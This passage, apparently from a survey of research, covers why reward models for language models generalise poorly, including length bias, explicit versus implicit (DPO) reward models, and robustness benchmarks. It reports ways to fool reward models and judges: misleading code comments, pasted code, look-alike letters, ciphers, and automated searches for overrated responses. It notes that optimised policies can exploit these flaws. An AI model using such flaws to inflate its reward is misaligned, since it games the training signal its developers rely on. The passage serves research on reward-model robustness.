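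Responses can also get longer without a learned reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a case in which responses were scored against a written marking scheme. About 90% of the marks were for things a response should include, and longer responses included more of these things.

Recent reward models rely partly on length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five of them, and all five favoured the longer candidate on a task about utilitarian judgements. Ten extra tokens multiplied the fitted odds of preferring a candidate by between 2 and 4. Yet adjusting for length changed the models' accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, so they must have learned much besides length. Their reliance on it is much milder than the all-or-nothing reliance in the digit experiment. Even so, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length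 and reward in a model trained to have no length bias. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, if the longer responses were also better.

### The widest margin

For linear models, we can derive exactly which fitting function gradient descent approaches. Suppose a reward model's only trainable part is a linear layer with weights w, and let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is log(1 + exp(−w·d)). If some w ranks every training pair correctly, so do many others, and scaling up any of them lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and only their direction affects the rankings.

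Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·d ≥ 1 for every training pair.

This is the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest score gap as large as possible for weights of a given size. Training moves towards it because each pair's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−w·d), so as the weights grow, the pairs with the smallest gaps supply almost all of the gradient.

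Suppose a reward model has two features, quality and length, and in every training pair the preferred response is ahead by 1 in quality and 3 in length. Either feature alone would rank every training pair correctly. The maximum-margin weights are 0.1 for quality and 0.3 for length, so each pair has a score gap of 1, of which length contributes 0.9. If the better response in a new pair is ahead by 1 in quality but behind by 1 in length, the gap is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the model scores the worse response higher. Length dominates only because it varies more than quality in the hidden representation, which is determined by pretraining.

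Adding the new pair to the training data changes the solution to a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length. In the limit, this one counterexample among 10,000 pairs removes the length bias.

In practice, training may stop far from that limit. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the gap between the direction and its limit typically shrinks only as 1/log t. With 9,999 pairs of the original kind, one counterexample and a step size of 0.5, a rough calculation suggests that the model needs tens of thousands of full passes over the data to rank the counterexample correctly. Reward-model training usually makes one pass or a few. Rare counterexamples can therefore affect the model much less than the theorem suggests, and developers would do better to collect many of them than to train for longer.

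The theorem also requires ordinary gradient descent and pairs that the model can rank perfectly. Preference labels often conflict, and Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, an optimiser in common use for language models, changes the bias. There are extensions to deep networks, and a theorem comparing two kinds of reward model builds on this bias. For deep ReLU networks without bias terms, training tends toward a stationary point of a similar margin problem, which need not be the best solution. (A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for the rest.)

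The maximum-margin account and simplicity bias can both hold, although they seem to conflict. A network that used both the digit and the photo could have kept its two classes further apart, yet the trained networks ignored the photo and ended with small margins. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured those margins by how far an input must move before its class changes, whereas the deep-network theorems define the margin relative to the size of the weights. A network can have a large margin relative to its weights even if its decision boundary passes close to the data.

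### What fine-tuning does to pretrained features

Developers usually train a reward model's new linear layer together with the pretrained language model beneath it. This can damage features that were useful outside the training data, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed for pretrained image networks in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared training only the new output layer (linear probing), training all the weights from the start (fine-tuning), and linear probing followed by fine-tuning.

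| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning gained about 2 points on familiar data and lost about 7 on shifted data, averaged over ten shifts. To see why, suppose the true answer is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained network computes exactly that sum as its one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The new output layer multiplies this feature by v, and every training example has x₂ = 0.

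Linear probing finds v = 1, which is correct on every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together but never changes b₂, because no training example involves x₂. Very small gradient steps keep v² − b₁² constant, here at −1, and fitting the data requires v·b₁ = 1, so v ends at 0.79 and b₁ at 1.27. The network still fits the training data perfectly, but its weight on x₂ is now 0.79 instead of 1. If v had started at 2, that weight would have ended at about 1.8. Fine-tuning from v = 1, where linear probing ends, changes nothing.

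Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good and the training data leave some directions unexplored, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing in those directions throughout training. Stopping early should therefore not help, and in their experiments it helped only a little. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy and linear probing 67.1%. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but is not large.

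Fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the shift was small. On CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of the CIFAR-10 training distribution, it scored 92.3% against 82.7%. It could also do better when the pretrained features were poor. So the theory does not imply that developers should freeze the language model, whose features come from predicting text and may not represent everything that makes a response good.

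For reward models, the theory suggests training the new layer alone at first, so that training the rest of the weights afterwards distorts the pretrained features less. Penalising changes to the hidden states has a similar aim. But the experiments used image classifiers, the largest of them a CLIP vision model, so whether distortion explains much of a reward model's failure has to be tested separately. The importance of pretraining seeds in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues does suggest that pretrained features strongly affect how a reward model scores unfamiliar responses.

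### Far from the data

Outside their training data, ReLU networks make predictions that are close to linear along any direction from the origin. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained simple feedforward networks on curved functions and followed their predictions outward from the origin. The predictions became straight lines almost immediately past the edge of the training data, where a linear fit explained more than 99% of their variation. For two-layer networks, they also proved that the slope along any such line approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks as 1/t at distance t from the origin.

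A reward model that extrapolated like this would continue whatever trend it had learned. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and then lose patience, but the training responses run from 50 to 200 words. The data contain only the rising part, so the score would still be rising at 1,000 words. In a modern language model the score can't rise forever, because the final hidden representation usually passes through a normalisation step that limits its size, and a linear layer applied to it can then only produce scores within a limited range.

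Xu and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network, given enough data, learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction. They connect this condition to spurious features. If camels appear only in deserts, the data don't extend in the direction where the background changes but the animal stays the same. Likewise, if every long answer in the preference data is also detailed, the data don't extend toward more length with less detail. The proofs assume extremely wide networks whose features barely change in training, and Zhao cautions that theorems of this type may not explain how networks learn features.

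In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found that predictions on eight datasets drifted toward a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input, such as the average label. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs lined up poorly with the directions that the weight matrices use, so the signal shrank from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms dominated the output.

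These findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues made inputs larger along a fixed direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed what the inputs contained. The bias-free ReLU networks in Kang and colleagues' theory are exactly linear when an input is scaled up, since doubling the input doubles the output. A network can continue its trend along the features it uses and still give a nearly constant output when an input has little of any of them.

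Kang and colleagues didn't test any models trained on pairwise comparisons, so what follows about reward models is an inference. If two strange responses both receive scores near the same constant, their scores will be almost equal, and a gap of 0.05 corresponds to a predicted preference of 51%. Shrinking the scores doesn't by itself reverse their order, but small differences unrelated to quality could then outweigh those that reflect it. We should therefore expect rankings on typical strange inputs to be not much better than chance.

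The level of the constant is also a problem. Kang and colleagues trained some classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best prediction without seeing the image is a reward of −3.5 for naming any class, which is worse than abstaining, so these models abstained more as the images became stranger. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no such safe default, because comparisons don't fix a zero point and nothing in the training objective places strange responses below ordinary bad ones.

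Mediocre scores for most strange responses may not keep a policy away from them, because optimisation can steer it towards the exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits specifically to mislead a classifier, its hidden representations grew larger and its outputs moved away from the constant. The researchers suggest that the altered images were aligned with the network's weights. Training a policy to raise a reward model's score is also a search for such inputs, although the inputs must be text that the policy writes.

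One exception to the drift toward a constant also appeared without any search. A network trained to estimate people's ages gave higher estimates as the researchers added speckled noise to the photos, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A very long answer could affect a reward model in the same way, because it is unlike the training data but has more of something the model already rewards. The evidence for drift on text comes from one small model, DistilBERT, classifying Amazon reviews. Even if large reward models do drift toward a constant on random gibberish, that would be weak evidence that they do so on the responses an optimised policy writes.

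## Why explicit and implicit reward models generalise differently

The formula that turns the network's output into a score also affects which of the functions that fit the training data a reward model learns. Two formulas are common, and reward models that differ only in which one they use can rank unfamiliar responses differently, even if they start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived a reason for this from the mathematics of training and then tested it.

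### Two formulas for a score

An explicit reward model is the design that Stiennon and colleagues used, with a linear layer on top of the hidden representation h(x, y). If the layer's weights are u, the score is

r(x, y) = u·h(x, y).

An implicit reward model has no added layer. Its score depends on how probable the language model finds the response:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from which training started, and β is a fixed number. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable scores 0.23, and one whose probability hasn't changed scores 0.

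The second formula comes from taking the equation for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solving it for the reward r. The result is the log ratio above plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this to design direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Any policy trained with DPO is therefore also an implicit reward model, and some developers use such policies to label new responses.

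### A gap without an explanation

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, they trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The two kinds did about equally well on the held-out pairs, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments, but the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments on the other datasets.

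Lin and colleagues also separated two kinds of shift. For a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For a response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses, but had a different language model write the responses. The implicit model did worse in both cases. They reported that its accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most across all five out-of-distribution settings.

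Even a gap of this size affected the policy. In each round of training, a reward model labelled fresh responses, and DPO then trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on those labels. The policy won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 before the first round. After two rounds, it won 13.9% when an explicit model did the labelling and 11.1% when an implicit model did.

### Does an implicit model have to learn to write?

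One proposed explanation is that implicit models must learn a harder task. An implicit model can raise a response's reward only by making the response more probable relative to the reference model, so it seems to have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. For many problems, writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses this difference to explain why RLHF usually produces better policies than DPO.

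Razin and colleagues prove that the argument fails for ranking accuracy. If we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β) and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, every correct response scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one, so the implicit model has perfect ranking accuracy. But its chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is 2.7 when β and δ are both 0.1. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model would still need hundreds of millions of attempts on average. With the same β, a margin of δ = 1 would allow a factor of about 22,000, but any positive margin is enough for perfect accuracy.

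The theorem shows only that such a model exists, so an experiment tested whether ordinary training finds one. It used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the preferred response was a valid route, and the rejected response was an invalid one. After training on 1,000 examples, implicit models based on Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for explicit models.

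The implicit models wrote no valid routes in one attempt at each of the 1,200 training and test prompts. Guessing would be expected to do about as well, since a random ordering of ten points traces any particular cycle about once in 181,000 tries. The models had learned to check routes almost perfectly without getting noticeably better at finding them. This doesn't refute the argument about policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing responses may partly explain why DPO and RLHF produce policies of different quality.

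### What one training step does to an unseen response

Their own explanation starts from a single gradient step on a pair in which people preferred response A to response B. They examine how this step changes the score of a response C that isn't in the training data. To simplify the algebra, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and that training changes only the last layer.

For an explicit model, the step adds ηg[h(A) − h(B)] to the weights u. Here η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, B. The score of C therefore changes by

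ηg · h(C)·[h(A) − h(B)].

C's reward rises if C's representation is more closely aligned with A's than with B's. C's wording affects its reward only through that representation. Pretrained language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so the reward of a paraphrase of A should rise along with A's, even if the two share no words.

The last layer of an implicit model is the language model's own output layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the probability of each token depends on the representation of the text before it. The change in C's score is then a sum over all pairings of a token in C with a token in A or B. To first order in η, a pairing with a token in A contributes

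ηgβ² · ρ · h(text before C's token)·h(text before A's token).

A pairing with a token in B contributes the same expression with a minus sign. The coefficient is

ρ = m − p − q + s,

where

- m is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 if they differ;
- p is the probability of C's token at the position in A;
- q is the probability of A's token at the position in C;
- s multiplies each token's probabilities at the two positions and adds up the products over the whole vocabulary.

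Suppose the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.5 each at both positions, and A contains "yes". If C also has "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If C has "certainly", ρ is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. When the texts before the two words have similar representations, this term raises C's score if C has "yes" and lowers it by the same amount if C has "certainly". This happens because probabilities must sum to one. When training makes "yes" more probable, part of the increase comes from words that could have stood in its place, and good synonyms are among the most likely of those.

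Terms from the rejected response can do the reverse. When training makes "no" less probable, some of the lost probability goes to "nope". Training can therefore lower an implicit model's score for a paraphrase of the preferred response while raising its score for a paraphrase of the rejected one.

### A case where the implicit model learns nothing useful

When each response is a single token, the sum is simple enough to prove a theorem about. Suppose the only responses in the training data are "yes" and "no". A step on a pair that prefers "yes" adds ηgβ·h(x) to the output weights for "yes" and subtracts the same amount from those for "no". No other token's weights change. If the model then has to rank "certainly" against "nope", it gives them equal rewards however long training continues, because training affects their probabilities only through the shared rescaling, which multiplies both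 by the same factor.

The theorem assumes the following:

- The hidden representations stay fixed.
- Every training response is one token long, and so is every response in the test.
- Each kind of model is capable of ranking the whole training set correctly.
- Training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the reference model is the starting model.

Under these conditions, both kinds of model eventually fit the training data perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% at every training step, whatever the hidden representations are, counting each tie as half correct. After enough steps, the explicit model correctly ranks every pair that the maximum-margin solution ranks correctly.

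The guarantee for the explicit model therefore depends on the quality of its representations. If the maximum-margin direction tracks length, the explicit model will favour length on new tokens too. The explicit model processes the whole response before scoring it, whereas the implicit model here scores the token using only the representation of the prompt, so it can't use representations of the response, however good they are.

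Razin and colleagues discuss an earlier theoretical result that is more favourable to implicit models. It is a proof that, under similar conditions, these models can generalise well to new prompts as long as the responses are the same ones used in training. The result is narrow because a policy rarely repeats the training responses word for word.

### Agreement in other words

One experiment tested the prediction with longer responses, using prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. The four preferred responses all agreed, in wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the four rejected ones all disagreed, in wordings such as "My judgement: never". Four small language models were trained on 80 prompts, and training updated all the weights, so the hidden representations could change.

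Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2% on both training and new prompts.

An accuracy of 2% is stranger than 50%, because it means the implicit models had learned a strong preference in the wrong direction, while the theorem predicts only ties. But in longer responses the terms in the sum don't have to cancel, and the formula for a single step allows this kind of reversal.

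They also tested whether the representations could explain the explicit models' success. Using the language models before reward training, they computed the maximum-margin direction from the original responses and applied it to the paraphrases. This direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for models already trained to follow instructions, and about 97% of them for the other models.

The test is small, with two paraphrases on each side. The preferred responses also opened with different phrases from the rejected ones. An explicit model could have relied partly on these openings, so its perfect score doesn't prove that it had learned to recognise agreement. The implicit models' failure is harder to dismiss, because they had the same data and starting representations as the explicit models.

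### Chat and maths

The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with three random seeds. In the chat setting, the reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. In the maths setting, the models trained on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions. RewardBench, a standard set of reward model tests, supplied further maths and code pairs.

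| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Chat, same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
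| Maths | RewardMATH, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat, same wording | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Maths | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The maths experiments support the theory most clearly. The two kinds of model were equally accurate on familiar data, but on other maths solutions the explicit models stayed near 99% while the implicit ones fell almost to chance. Razin and colleagues treat the shift as a change of wording within one domain, but the dataset also changed, so the pairs may have differed in other ways.

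The chat results are less clear-cut than the overall ranking. Explicit models won every comparison on paraphrased responses, but they had already done so on the original ones. Paraphrasing lowered both types' scores by about the same amount, 6.5 percentage points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit models. Translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' by only about 3. If reliance on particular tokens fully explained the difference in generalisation, translation should have hurt the implicit models most, since it replaces nearly all the words.

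The chat data mainly show that implicit models are worse than explicit ones at ranking chat responses. They are only weak evidence that rewording harms implicit models more. This could still fit the theory, because ordinary test responses are also new combinations of tokens, so a model that depends on tokens should do worse on them even without rewording. The implicit models also had less accuracy to lose to rewording.

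When the domain changed, the implicit models generally did as well or better. After chat training, they ranked maths and code pairs from RewardBench more accurately than pairs from their own training distribution. After maths training, both kinds of model scored slightly below chance on chat, but the implicit models were much more accurate on code. The analysis of gradient steps doesn't predict this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work. The advantage doesn't necessarily contradict Lin and colleagues' earlier results, because they worked mainly with chat, summaries and instruction following and left code and reasoning for later study.

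### How much the comparison can establish

The researchers changed only the formula for the score, whereas most comparisons of reward models change several things, such as the data and the base model. Both kinds of model fitted more than 99% of the training pairs. We can therefore attribute the differences in accuracy to the formula with some confidence, at least for models of this size trained in this way. Other learning rates and values of β gave the same pattern.

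Unlike the explicit score, the implicit score uses the representations of unfinished responses and subtracts the log probability under a reference model. To test whether either difference caused the gap in generalisation, the researchers trained an explicit model on the average of all the representations in a response, and an implicit model without the reference term. Neither change removed the gap with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the chat setting.

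A generative reward model is a language model that is asked whether a response is good, and its score is the probability of the token "Yes". Like an implicit model, it gets its score from token probabilities, but it computes that probability after processing the whole response. It ranked all the paraphrases in the agreement test correctly, and after maths training it scored 91.8% on the RewardBench maths pairs. This suggests that the problem comes from using the probability of the response's own tokens as the score, rather than from using token probabilities in general.

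The theory is less conclusive when the hidden representations change during training. The one-step formulas then gain extra terms that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. The experiments trained all the weights and mostly agreed with the predictions, so the extra terms probably don't cancel the effect, but no theorem rules that out. The 50% result also doesn't extend to longer responses, as the 2% accuracy on paraphrases shows.

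The training was also unusual, because the models went through one or two thousand comparisons five times, until they ranked almost all of them correctly. In practice, reward models often train on many more comparisons for only one or two passes, and conflicting labels prevent a perfect fit. Lin and colleagues trained for one or two passes and found no gap between explicit and implicit models on familiar data and a modest gap on unfamiliar data, which may be closer to what most developers would see.

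Razin and colleagues also considered only scores for complete responses. Some developers use implicit rewards to score individual tokens or steps, especially in reasoning tasks. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that such token-level rewards often generalise poorly, citing noise from dividing the credit for one final outcome among many tokens. This problem is separate from competition between synonyms, and a model could have both.

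All the accuracy figures come from fixed pairs of responses. The explicit models also scored the two responses in a pair further apart. On familiar chat data, the gap was 1.01 standard deviations of the score, compared with 0.81 for the implicit models. Earlier theoretical work found that wider gaps give reinforcement learning a stronger signal. This helps a policy improve when the ranking is right, but it would also move the policy faster toward any response that the explicit model overrates.

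## Accuracy tests on deliberately changed inputs

Researchers test reward models by taking pairs of responses whose ranking is known, changing one thing that should not affect which response is better, and running the model again. If accuracy falls, the change is responsible. The changes tested include translations, typing errors, new topics and misleading comments.

### Prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of shifted prompts and shifted responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used one reward model, built on the text encoder DeBERTa, and the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. To shift the inputs, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

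| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and made the model more overconfident, while translating the prompts lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

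The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the responses at random. As they changed more words, accuracy fell before confidence did, so the model was most overconfident on mildly damaged text. On badly damaged text, its confidence had also fallen, and it was better calibrated than on clean text. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that other networks' outputs drift toward a constant. However, the original labels may no longer apply to summaries made largely of random words.

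Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The model could evidently rank many summaries without using the post they summarised. This result may be specific to summaries, since a reader can often spot a clumsy one without seeing the original.

They also tried to detect shifted inputs from the scores alone. Their measure ranked a translated pair of responses as more unusual than an English pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure depends on the absolute level of the scores, which training on comparisons does not determine, so there is little reason to expect it to work well for other reward models.

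### Distant topics and misleading cues

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing. Some were extreme, such as training on Python problems and testing on American history. Others were probes, designed to reveal whether a model had learned a particular wrong lesson.

Reward models based on LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, generalised well under the extreme shifts. One trained on Python problems ranked 84% of history answers correctly. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles written out as text, reached 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

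Accuracy varied widely between probes. One set of prompts offered rewards for disobeying the instructions. A simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. A model trained on maths problems ranked only 46% of these response pairs correctly. The Python-trained model, which had done well on history, scored 42% on science questions where the prompt asked for a wrong answer. However, a model trained on visual puzzles reached 94% on one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

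The language model was capable of learning the right rule in these cases. When Clymer and colleagues trained the same model on examples of the target task, it reached 92% accuracy on the reward offers and 95% on the requests for wrong answers. The earlier failures occurred because other rules fitted the original training data equally well, so training on that data did not favour the right one.

In most cases, a few examples were enough to change which rule the model learned. Replacing six of 650 training examples with examples of the target task often changed the results completely. An exception was a model trained on pairs in which the better response was always shorter, which kept failing on pairs in which the better response was longer even when those made up 10% of its training data. The earlier calculation about rare counterexamples would lead us to expect this kind of persistence.

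**Low-perplexity text.** Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a simple rule that always picks the response with the lower perplexity. The reward models picked the same response as this rule on 70% of test pairs, and the correct response on only 66%. They also tended to do badly on the same shifts as the rule (correlation 0.7).

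This is odd, because a reward model's new final layer starts with random weights and has no built-in reason to score likely text higher. Clymer and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Low perplexity might mark the tasks that the language model is able to do. But ability was near its maximum on most tasks and had almost no correlation with how well the reward models generalised.
- The models might have learned low perplexity as a spurious feature, since it often went with the better response in training. In that case, training sets where the rule worked better should have produced models that shared more of its mistakes. They did so only weakly (a correlation of 0.2).
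- Features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, might be easier for reward training to pick up. Perplexity would then be a symptom, not the cause.

They lean toward the last explanation but call their evidence for it weak. That explanation would fit the finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that pretraining seeds strongly affect which responses a reward model selects. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose with model size on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probes, and larger models' mistakes overlapped more with those of the perplexity rule.

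Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 difficult shifts into a benchmark and tried seven training methods. The method that generalised best averages the network's internal activations for good responses and for bad ones, then scores new responses along the direction between the two averages. It was less accurate than standard fine-tuning on familiar data (86% against 94%), and it stayed near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts, where the direction it found apparently had little to do with following instructions. The comparison is also somewhat biased against standard fine-tuning, because the researchers picked the 15 shifts partly for being hard for it.

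### The same meaning in other words

Better reward models have appeared since these early tests. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests ten of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench by applying 28 transformations to that benchmark's pairs. Each transformation keeps the meaning of the text, or at least should not change which response is better. The table gives accuracy before and after nine of the transformations for two models, an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2) and a 70-billion-parameter language model trained to choose between responses (Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B).

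| Change | 8B reward model | 70B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation marks around all texts | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| One word deleted from each text | 91% → 89% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Prompt in a simple cipher (Rot-13) | 91% → 66% | 95% → 86% |
| Answer formats of two maths solutions swapped | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
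| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the better program, "# good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| The other program pasted in after the end of each | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

The two rows about comments give the clearest comparison. Python ignores comments, and adding the same one to both programs did not lower either model's accuracy. Accuracy collapsed only when the comments contradicted the quality of the code, so both models must have given more weight to what the comments said about the code than to the code itself. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model in the same study fell from 96% to 10%.

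The maths result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. Its correct solutions always put the answer in a box, and its incorrect ones always put it under a heading. A model could therefore gain accuracy from the format alone, and the 8-billion-parameter model apparently did. The swap did not affect InternLM2-20B, another leading model. Such differences matter when choosing a reward model, because the explicit model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations.

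The paraphrase result is less certain. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. If a paraphrase removes the flaw that made a response worse, the label ranking that response lower is wrong, and the drop in accuracy makes the reward model look worse than it is. Razin and colleagues found a smaller drop for their explicit reward models when they paraphrased chat responses.

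When Wu and colleagues encoded only the prompt with a cipher, the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model (GRM-Llama3-8B) fell from 92% to 28%. This also limits what we can conclude from LeVine and colleagues. Prompts may matter little for ranking summaries, but accuracy depends heavily on them when the better response is the one that does what the prompt asks.

### Using the reward model to find its own errors

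People devised all of these changes by hand. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) automated the search. To find good responses that a reward model underrates, they use a language model trained to write good responses, which proposes its most likely next tokens at each step. The search chooses among these tokens mainly by how much each lowers the reward model's score. Because this model proposed every token, the result should be a good response with a low score. To find overrated bad responses, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the score.

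A case counts as a failure if a new good response scores below the original bad one, or a new bad response scores above the original good one. Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, check that the good responses are still good and the bad ones still bad. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on two safety datasets, and compared it with random edits and with prompting a language model to change named attributes.

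The guided search was clearly better at finding underrated good responses, where the other methods mostly failed. The simpler methods did about as well at finding overrated bad responses. This weakens the result, because optimisation pushes a model towards overrated responses. The search also relies on the reward model to score unfinished responses, although the reward model was trained only on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang add that their method finds examples of failure but doesn't explain them, and that it can't find every failure.

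### Long responses and agent transcripts

More recent tests cover inputs that were rare when most preference datasets were made. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim or a harmful passage at a known position in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The better response in each pair differed only in having a true or harmless passage there. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, missed more errors as responses got longer, especially errors in the middle. Length had much less effect on the explicit reward model, the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as in the table above, but it was better at catching errors near the end than elsewhere.

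This may explain why pasted code reduced that model's accuracy to 15%. After the change, the better program ends with the worse one's code and the worse program ends with the better one's. A model that gives most weight to the end of a response would rank them the wrong way round. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs from four length ranges. For explicit models, the range made little difference to accuracy on long responses. A change in length alone therefore need not reduce accuracy, even though many reward models use length as a shortcut.

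Agents produce another kind of input, transcripts that mix messages with calls to software tools and their results. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,171 pairs of transcripts, with the same request and available tools within each pair. They made some of the worse transcripts by slightly editing good ones, for example so that the plan ignored the user's latest change of mind. They also roughly matched the transcripts in each pair for length and format, so that a reward model could not use those features to identify the better one.

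The best evaluator averaged 70%, and the best explicit reward model scored less than a point lower. On refusals of unsafe requests, explicit models scored between 49% and 59%. With only 51 such pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points, so these scores are consistent with guessing. Several evaluators fell below chance on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, but the longest transcript has fewer than 30,000, so that result probably comes from very few pairs. Wang and colleagues also found that judges often rewarded needless tool calls over a direct answer, which a policy could easily exploit.

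### The same content in 23 languages

Translation can change scores substantially while leaving rankings almost intact. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models and four prompted judges on RewardBench pairs in English and in professional translations into 22 languages. Ranking accuracy was often above 90%, but when they accepted every response above a single cut-off score, the share accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

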